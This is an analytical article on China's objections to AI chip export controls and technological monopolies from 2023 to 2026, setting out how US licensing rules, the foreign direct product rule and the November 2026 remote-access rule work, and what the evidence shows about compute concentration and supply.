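# China's objection to technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures in AI

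## What China's documents say, from 2023 to 2026

Since October 2023, the Chinese government has objected in official texts on artificial intelligence to "technological monopolies" and to economic pressure that keeps technology from other countries. It objects mainly to limits on the chips used to train and run AI systems, and mainly to the conduct of the United States, although it never accuses the United States by name in these texts. Chinese officials treat this as a matter of AI governance, arguing that foreign limits on chips, closed groups of states and concentrated control of the technology endanger both the supply of AI and every country's chance to use it. The US government and its allies describe the limits on chips as security measures.

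The dispute is mainly about how few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that AI developers use. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print their finest circuits. Chips are one part of the AI supply chain, which *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), an issue brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, defines as all the physical and virtual resources used to build and deploy models. *AI Supply Chain*, a page from GCSCC, a cybersecurity centre at Oxford, calls that chain "highly concentrated".

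A supplier's government has leverage over buyers who have no alternative supplier. An export control requires a company to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American system. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls also cover chipmaking equipment, notably ASML's EUV machines.

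### The Initiative of October 2023

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the first of the Chinese texts on 18 October 2023, one day after BIS tightened its chip rules. Its English version is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), or the Initiative. Officials had probably been drafting it for some time, though the timing makes it look like a reply to the new rules. It has eleven points, on subjects as far apart as personal data and military AI, and China's grievance was already a year old.

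The objection appears in the fourth point. The government opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" when the purpose is "to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also objects to states using "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to put up barriers and disrupt the worldwide supply of what AI developers need.

"Drawing ideological lines" here means deciding which countries to share technology with based on their political systems. "Exclusive groups" are the coalitions that coordinate those decisions. The government names none, but it is probably referring to an agreement earlier in 2023 in which the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in limiting sales of chipmaking machines.

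Chinese officials use "technological monopolies" to mean control of a key technology by a few states or firms that can deny it to others. This is looser than the meaning in competition law, which concerns a firm's power over a market. Chinese scholars write in the same way. In *大国博弈背景下人工智能对全球产业链安全的影响与治理*, an article on AI and the security of global industrial chains, Yang, Zhang and Li (2024) treat "compute monopoly" (算力垄断) as a result of rivalry between great powers. They count technological dependence and closed markets among the effects of this monopoly and of the accompanying contests over data and algorithms. In this usage, the problem includes both Nvidia's market share and a government's power to decide who may buy from Nvidia.

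The term "unilateral coercive measures" comes from the United Nations, where it means economic pressure that one state or group of states applies to another without Security Council authority. The General Assembly has passed resolutions against such measures since the 1990s, usually aimed at sanctions and usually opposed by the United States and its allies, who dispute the concept. By applying the term to AI, the Chinese government treats a licensing rule as the same kind of measure as an embargo. This is contestable but shrewd, because many developing countries have voted against embargoes for decades and already know the term.

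The sentences around the objection give the moral grounds for it. The government holds that all countries have the same right to build and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It also calls for sharing AI knowledge and releasing AI technologies "under open-source terms", meaning licences that let anyone use and alter them. In the last point, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries, and for help for developing ones.

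Together, the clauses form an argument that every country has an equal right to develop AI, that a few states control technology the others need for it, that those states shut others out on political grounds, and that this damages a supply chain everyone relies on. Few governments would reject the equal right in the abstract. How concentrated control is, and how much damage the restrictions do, are questions of fact. US officials deny the political motive. The argument also has a gap, because a right to develop AI does not obviously include a right to buy another country's best chips, and the Initiative does not explain why it would.

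### The complaint as a safety risk

The complaint reappeared in September 2024 in the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), or the Safety Framework. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it expressly to implement the Initiative. The Safety Framework divides AI risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its application. It groups the inherent risks under models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. The complaint appears in the third entry for AI systems, 3.1.3(c), titled "Risks of supply chain security".

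TC260 notes that the AI industry relies on "a highly globalized supply chain". It warns that "certain countries" may resort to unilateral coercive measures, "such as technology barriers and export restrictions", and so "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain", which could cut supplies of chips, software and tools. This is more direct than the Initiative, which implies but does not state that export controls are coercive measures. The Chinese text of the Initiative already had an equivalent of "maliciously", though the English text did not.

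The entry is oddly placed. The neighbouring entries, on backdoors in software toolkits and attacks on computing infrastructure, concern weaknesses of the systems themselves, but a foreign government's licensing decision is not a property of any AI system. The placement would be easier to defend if the entry covered dependence on irreplaceable parts in general, since that is a built-in weakness whoever exploits it. It would then also have to include disruptions such as an earthquake in Taiwan or a fire at a key factory, but TC260 mentions only the conduct of states.

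The remedy does not quite match the risk either. In technical measure 4.1.3(d), which addresses this group of risks, the committee tells developers, service providers and users "to fully consider the supply chain security" of their chips, software, tools, computing infrastructure and data sources, and to track flaws and repair them promptly. Prompt repairs help when a chip is faulty, but not when a company cannot obtain one. Among the Safety Framework's broader governance measures, the committee also recommends more diverse sources of supply, which addresses the risk more directly. Chinese companies should presumably favour suppliers that are not subject to foreign licensing.

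In a short line on data and models, TC260 says that Chinese developers "should comply with export control requirements" when they provide models and algorithms abroad. The committee therefore accepts export controls as a legitimate instrument of the state, so the Chinese objection must be to the purpose or effects of particular controls, not to export controls as such.

TC260 published a second version on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from Europe's standardization expert in China, reports that the new version keeps the overall structure of the first and adds a third class of risks, for wider effects on society and the environment. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists supply-chain security among the new version's governance measures, so the framework clearly still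 covers the subject. Neither account reports that the committee dropped the 2024 entry, but neither repeats the charge against "certain countries", so they don't establish whether the accusation remains.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that version 2.0 of the document is not binding and judge that its main intended readers are Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. If the same holds for the first version, the supply-chain entry is mainly a warning to Chinese industry rather than a message to Washington. They also note that the acknowledgments to version 2.0 include Huawei, a long-standing target of US export restrictions.

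The entry also appears in Western catalogues of AI risk. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) presents a database, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that now holds 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, sorted by cause and by area of harm. PromptRiskDB, a public catalogue that uses the same categories, reproduces TC260's passage on its page *Risks from AI systems (Risks of supply chain security)* and files it under "Competitive dynamics", as a risk that arises before anyone deploys a system.

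Competitive dynamics is a poor fit for TC260's concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines the category as a race in which developers or states rush ahead and become more likely to release unsafe systems. TC260 is worried about missing parts, which has little to do with rushing. The repository's category for power centralization looks closer to the Chinese idea of monopoly, but Slattery and colleagues reserve it for concentration that AI itself drives. In the Chinese account, concentration in the chip industry comes first and causes the trouble for AI. Inclusion in the repository is also not an endorsement, since its compilers collect risks from existing frameworks without judging the politics behind them.

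### Milder words: the UN resolution and the Action Plan

In July 2024, two months before the Safety Framework came out, the UN General Assembly adopted a China-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. It passed by consensus, as Xi (2026) later noted in Shanghai in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, so no member state, including the United States, insisted on a vote. Reaching consensus required vague wording. On trade, the resolution calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, without mentioning monopolies or coercion. Chinese diplomats can read this as a criticism of chip controls, even if their American counterparts see only a description of how markets ought to work.

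On 26 July 2025, the World AI Conference in Shanghai published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (the Action Plan), a thirteen-point document by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its English text omits the 2023 Initiative's references to technological monopolies, unilateral coercive measures, ideological lines and exclusive groups. It uses "we need to" where the Initiative used "we oppose".

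The complaint survives only as a call, in the second point, to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The phrase comes at the end of a list about research platforms and regulatory coordination, and the list doesn't name anyone as responsible for the barriers. The term could cover export licences, incompatible technical standards or expensive patents.

The fifth point of the Action Plan, on open-source software, calls for "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". This wording implies that governments may withhold sensitive technology, which is how US officials defend their chip controls. The Action Plan does not define sensitive technology or set out a procedure for deciding what counts, so it does not settle the real disagreement, which is over what technology is sensitive.

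In 2023 China also emphasized equal access to AI as a right that others should not obstruct, but the Action Plan emphasizes assistance with infrastructure, training, and joint laboratories, and help for developing countries in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". China can offer this help without first establishing who is to blame for the shortage.

The Chinese government still objected to technological monopolies, however. When Premier Li Qiang opened the conference on the day the Action Plan appeared, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

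### Xi's speech and the Chair's Statement, July 2026

Xi spoke at the conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In a passage on safety, right after calling for AI to be kept under human control, he urged countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to reject placing one country's security above that of others. In Chinese diplomatic usage, overstretching national security means labelling ordinary commerce a security matter in order to restrict it.

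In the 2023 Initiative, the government condemned monopoly and coercion themselves. Xi instead criticized the security justification for them. He had just listed several real security questions that AI raises, so he needed a way to distinguish genuine security measures from overstretched ones, but the speech offers no test for this.

Press reports made Xi sound blunter. The German broadcaster DW had him telling the forum that no single country should dominate the AI industry. In the official Chinese and English texts, Xi said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and compared international cooperation to a symphony. DW's paraphrase is close to his meaning but stronger. Neither "monopoly" nor "dominate" appears in the speech, which ends by promising greater openness and practical action. Xi used the musical image to introduce the World AI Cooperation Organization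 (WAICO), an intergovernmental body whose founding agreement 29 countries signed that month. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, omits the solo performance but keeps the sentence on national security, which suggests that the ministry regarded the security sentence, rather than the image, as policy.

The conference's closing document, which Jiemian published in full as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), is even gentler. Article 12 proposes that governments consider writing common rules for AI trade, promote "inclusive cooperation on AI industrial and supply chains", let companies from all countries compete fairly, and keep those chains stable. Neither the statement nor Xi's speech uses "technology blockade", the phrase Chinese officials often use for export controls.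 The statement's strongest language is in the preamble, which mentions an "unfair distribution of power" without identifying who holds it.

China's promise of openness also narrowed over these years. In 2023 the government wanted AI technologies made public on open-source terms, with no exceptions. By 2025 it called for sharing non-sensitive resources. Article 3 of the Chair's Statement says open-source development should proceed "in a responsible manner", with respect for intellectual property and "the independent choices of enterprises".

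Several specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of comments on the conference, saw the same tension. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cited media reports that restrictions on access to Chinese open-source models might be coming, and could not tell whether the motive was safety or fear of leaking know-how. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China read Xi's speech as a sign that China would not abandon open source yet, partly because popular Chinese models give it a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If Schaefer is right, the Chinese government would be willing to create the kind of dependence it objects to.

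### Why the wording changes

One explanation for the uneven tone is that China softens its wording whenever other governments must agree to it. Much of the record fits this explanation. The sharply worded Initiative and Safety Framework needed no foreign consent, while the softer UN resolution needed everyone's. The two Shanghai conferences allow a closer comparison because each produced a Chinese leader's speech and a conference document for much the same audience. Both times, the speech was more pointed. Li spoke of an exclusive game, while the Action Plan mentioned only barriers. Xi's speech included a call for opposition, while the Chair's Statement does not oppose any state's conduct on trade.

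The need for others' approval does not explain the change in language between 2023 and 2026. Xi did not need anyone's approval in either year, yet his 2026 speech does not mention monopolies, coercive measures or supply chains. A month earlier, a foreign ministry spokesperson was equally free to use stronger language but was just as mild. China Daily (2026) quotes the spokesperson's call for an "open, equal, fair and non-discriminatory environment", which is close to the language of the UN resolution.

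By then, the need for consent cannot have been the only reason. Xi was hosting the founding of WAICO, and a host who wants more members has a reason to avoid making them take sides. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, mentions that a US–China dialogue on AI was taking shape and that Chinese models were approaching the frontier. The dialogue would give China a reason for restraint towards Washington, and the models' progress makes it harder to present China as shut out of AI. The texts fit all these explanations about equally well.

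## How US chip export controls work, and what China says of them

Chinese ministries are blunter when responding to a specific American rule than when discussing AI governance. BIS released new chip restrictions on 16 November 2026, and the next day foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called them "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo also accused the United States of interfering in trade between China and other countries. The Ministry of Commerce made a similar complaint and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It had already objected in June to the "abuse" of export controls, as Xinhua reported in *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor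 industrial, supply* (2026).

China uses the term "long-arm jurisdiction" for one country applying its law to conduct in another. Anyone can check whether the US rules do this by reading them, but it is harder to establish whether they are abusive, because that depends on the purpose of the controls and how far they go.

### How a chip comes to need a licence

BIS first rates the chip. Since October 2023 its main measure has been total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 gives roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the H100 runs twice as fast, so the TPP comes out the same. (Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high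 as these, which depend on skipping zeros in the data. BIS does not count that shortcut.)

BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. The density measure stops designers from splitting a powerful processor into several small ones that each stay under the TPP limit. A data-centre chip falls into the most restricted class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. For a second class of weaker chips, the seller may only have to notify BIS before the sale. The processors in ordinary phones and laptops fall outside both classes.

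The next check is the destination. Sales of restricted chips to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, need a licence. The October 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for all 22 of those countries and Macau, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. This means that BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant gives it a strong reason to grant one.

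The same rule also requires a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations, including Huawei, and exporters need licences to sell them a much wider range of goods. The intended use alone can also make a licence necessary. Converge Digest's *Summary of new US multilateral controls* lists two such uses that BIS added in October 2022, supercomputers in China and the development or production of chips there.

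Under these rules, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, needed a US licence to buy an H100, while an unrelated Singaporean company did not. In June, China's commerce ministry called on the United States to stop "discriminatory measures against China". The complaint is accurate on this point, because the subsidiary's treatment depends on its parent's nationality rather than its own conduct. But BIS applies the same test to Russian and Iranian companies, so the rules discriminate against a group of embargoed states, not only China.

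### Chips and machines made outside the United States

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a licence requirement that covered only goods shipped from the United States would achieve little. BIS therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools.

Suppose a Chinese firm designs an AI processor and orders it from TSMC. TSMC's factories use American machines to deposit and etch the chip's layers, which makes the processor a "direct product" of US technology. If it also exceeds the performance limits, TSMC needs a US licence to send it to China, although no American company is a party to the sale. BIS used a version of this rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips. The October 2022 rule extended the method to advanced AI chips and to goods for Chinese supercomputers.

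This rule is long-arm jurisdiction in any ordinary sense, since it applies American law to a sale between a Taiwanese and a Chinese company when the factory uses American tools. It works only because advanced factories cannot do without those tools, so it is also the clearest case of what Chinese officials mean by a technological monopoly.

To control chipmaking equipment, the United States needed help from the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Japan, home of Tokyo Electron and several other important toolmakers. The China Project's *The latest U.S. chip export controls* describes the October 2023 update as bringing US rules into line with Dutch and Japanese ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security then extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). *Understanding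 the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the package offered exemptions to reward countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, that adopt matching controls.

"Unilateral" is a poor description of this part of the system, because Dutch officials decide on ASML's licences under Dutch law. The United States still influenced their decisions, since a government that declined to restrict exports of its own machines could expect the United States to try to restrict them instead.

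### From the first rule to the H200

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections, and sold them to China legally. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the rules by the think tank CSIS, argues that BIS put too much weight on interconnect speed and underestimated how far developers could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips.

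The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect test a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the aim as limiting China's access to technology for modernising its military. Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the rules, the H20. It has a total processing performance of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2 that apply to the weaker band of chips.

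In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended chip export licensing to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, and embargoed countries remained shut out. Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland, faced a national ceiling of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, though companies that met American security standards could buy more. The rule also restricted exports of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for the most advanced closed systems.

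Nvidia attacked the rule, and the European Commission objected that it limited sales to some EU members and not others. An update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would not enforce them. Of all the American measures, this one came closest to what China condemned in the Initiative, because it openly ranked countries and limited purchases by states that had no dispute with the United States. But it never took effect.

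Because the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of the earlier controls, its suspension left companies unsure which of the old requirements still applied, including the one for Chinese subsidiaries abroad. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance saying it would enforce that requirement, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Data centres could keep using the chips they already had. China's commerce ministry made its June complaint in response to a question about American moves to close "regulatory loopholes", which probably meant this guidance.

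US policy on direct sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence. It relented in July, and in August agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. After a summit with Xi later that year, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory.

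In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security put this into a rule, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The volume sold to China may not exceed half of what the seller supplies to American customers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that applicants must also show that the sale leaves enough capacity for American buyers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that the chips have passed independent testing in the United States. The chips therefore travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this route.

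Under this policy BIS approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested for China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The records, dated 11 May 2026, mark the sales as approved but not shipped.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s arrived in August under Chinese import licences, on terms that kept most of each buyer's US-approved allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without explanation, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story. About 600,000 H200s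 were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

As of early December 2026, American companies may sell H200-class chips to China if BIS grants a licence, and the published summary of the November rule lists no change to this. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is far above the limit for case-by-case review. Yet few chips are being shipped, partly because of the Chinese government.

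These licensed sales do not fit the phrase "technology blockade", but they lend some support to China's charge of abuse. The US government approves chips for companies it lists as military and takes a quarter of the chips' value in tariffs, so it is weighing something besides security.

### The rule of November 2026

Until last month a Chinese company could also avoid the controls by renting access to chips abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Europe or South-East Asia could therefore buy restricted chips legally and let Chinese customers use them remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this "a path of least resistance"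 for companies that cannot import the chips.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It regulates renting indirectly, by controlling the supply of chips to data centres. Sellers need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS will review applications case by case.

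"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which is roughly 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, or about 330 B200s. This threshold is low for AI training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its 2024 model V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so that cluster would have had nearly three times the threshold. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work as a single system.

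The control also applies to a chip after its sale. If a data centre operator buys chips for European customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese one, the company holding the chips at that point needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original purchase. US rules usually exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of American parts, but BIS has removed that exemption for this control. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable.

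The new rule may require a British company, Nscale, to get American permission to keep serving a Singaporean customer from a data centre in Norway. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nscale supplies the chips to ByteDance from that data centre through a contract with ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary. The subsidiary brought in 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Two thousand B200s come to about 72,000,000 TPP, six times the threshold.

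Guo's phrase "long-arm jurisdiction" describes this well, as does the commerce ministry's complaint about interference in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. An exemption from the licence requirement could soften the effect. It covers commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see, because BIS does not consider them the same kind of security threat. Recommendation is central to ByteDance's business, so how much of its foreign computing needs a licence will depend on what it uses that computing for.

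The rule's other main part now requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. A sale is exempt if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States and the seller files reports. An American cloud company can therefore buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a sale to a Malaysian competitor requires one.

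This goes beyond the charge of interfering in China's trade, because it affects sales that involve no Chinese company. A bank in São Paulo needs American approval to buy chips for its own use, but its American rival does not. The requirement is meant to stop chips from being diverted to China, but it burdens companies in third countries and gives exempt American firms a commercial advantage over them.

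BIS also says it will watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond with restrictions on imports from those countries, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export system. This part of the rule best fits the word "coercion", because the United States is threatening other states with economic harm, possibly in unrelated trade, unless they enforce an American policy.

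Chip manufacturers must presume that any advanced processor they make is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has now reduced the ways they can do so. The options depend on where the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is located. A parent company's location therefore determines how the rules treat companies that design chips, as well as those that buy or rent them.

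The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country tiers, the country ceilings and the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so American law still covers foreign-made AI chips wherever they are sent.

Guo spoke of the rights of Chinese enterprises and the stability of supply chains. Both Chinese ministries said the rule went against understandings between the two countries, which the commerce ministry attributed to their leaders. Neither ministry objected on behalf of Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia or Thailand, developing countries whose companies now need American permission to buy advanced chips, although equal access for such countries is the moral basis of the Initiative.

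## Whether the controls disrupt supply chains and limit access

China's case against the controls depends on three factual claims: that a few countries and companies control the inputs to AI, that US restrictions disrupt their supply, and that poorer countries lose access to AI as a result. The evidence for the first claim is strong. The second is true for Chinese companies, but there was little sign of disruption elsewhere until last month. The third is mostly untested, because Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil came under the new licence requirement less than three weeks ago.

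### How concentrated the inputs are

In 2025, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries together had 10 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). These commonly used figures come from a panel of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025.

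The panel took these shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, for which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues listed clusters from public sources. They estimate that the list covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Chinese companies have good reasons not to advertise clusters of restricted chips, so China's true share may be higher. The list also assigns clusters to countries by location, not by user, so the B200s that ByteDance rents in Norway would count as Norwegian.

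The main suppliers' market shares are easier to establish. The panel, citing the OECD, reports that Nvidia has at least 80 per cent of the world market in chip design, as do TSMC in leading-edge manufacturing and ASML in EUV lithography. In each of three other markets, the three largest suppliers together have more than 60 per cent: high-bandwidth memory (the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, known as HBM), cloud computing and paid access to AI models.

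China is therefore right about concentration. But by the same figures, China is the second-largest holder of AI computing power, with 1.5 times as much as all countries outside the top two combined. Chinese institutions also produced 35 notable AI models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 13 from the rest of the world. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites an Oxford count of only 32 countries with data centres for advanced AI development. The government of any other country could reasonably see China as one of the few states that control the technology.

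The figures don't show that export controls caused the imbalance. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML led their markets before October 2022, and American companies spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones do. The panel does not estimate what China's share would be if its companies could buy freely, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of the controls.

### Supply to Chinese companies

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and its campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the campus has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

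Huawei does not publish such a figure, so Cottier and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated it from satellite images. They counted and measured the buildings' cooling units to work out how much heat the equipment inside could give off, and so how much power it could draw. Moving fans and water vapour suggested that three of the four main AI buildings were running. To work out which chips were probably inside, they used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed four months from sale to installation. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

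A 910C has about 76 per cent of the performance of an H100, so the site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. The 90 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the upper end is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will be equivalent to 141,000 H100s in early 2028, after Huawei finishes another building.

A comparison of two sites could mislead if China spread its chips over more places. Cottier and Bye searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, also found a gap in total chip output. They multiplied the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip, and concluded that Huawei produces roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia.

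The controls cause much of this gap. Huawei's main bottleneck is HBM, which the United States has restricted since December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei this year, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories make more. Over the same period, the performance of each chip becomes a larger part of the problem, because Huawei's manufacturers cannot buy EUV machines and have to use older processes.

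Other causes are unrelated to US licensing. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and badly documented, which gives developers a reason to prefer Nvidia even when the chips are equally fast. The Chinese government is also keeping chips out. About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for its approval, and together they have as much processing power as seven Horingers.

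Chinese companies have filled part of the gap by renting computing power abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote use of foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s this year. All the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March come to about 690,000. The November rule targets this rented capacity, so it could hurt more than the earlier limits on sales.

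The Chinese developer Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of the year, but the rule could delay the release until 2027.

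These forecasts come from companies with an interest in the outcome. Moonshot's forecast describes a complete loss of access, but the rule requires licences, which BIS may grant. Z.AI was also already behind schedule, which one source blamed partly on American developers getting better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). That part of the delay would come from private companies protecting their products, so repealing the chip rules would not remove it.

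DeepSeek has gone further in replacing American chips. It said this month that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). When SemiAnalysis published *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an earlier study of Huawei's chip output, DeepSeek still ran most of its traffic on Western hardware, and its attempt to use Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. But DeepSeek's announcement covers only answering users' questions, which is easier to move to new chips than training is.

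The controls make AI chips scarcer in China and slow AI development there, as intended, and US officials would count Moonshot's forecast as a success. Scarcity and delay in China do not establish the Safety Framework's charge that the controls disrupt the *global* supply chain.

### Supply to everyone else

Recent prices mostly suggest that the controls have not disrupted the global supply chain, since disruption would mean higher prices or longer waits for buyers outside China. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reports that black-market prices for a rack of Nvidia's B300 processors had surged to $2.8 million. Nvidia had by then set its cloud partners a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese business. Yet the ordinary rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia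 data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026).

A fall of 7 per cent over less than a month could have many causes, and a rack sold on the black market is a different product from an hour's rental. Still, it makes sense that black-market and rental prices would move in opposite directions. When Chinese customers cannot rent a chip, its owner has to find another customer, and other customers gain from the extra supply.

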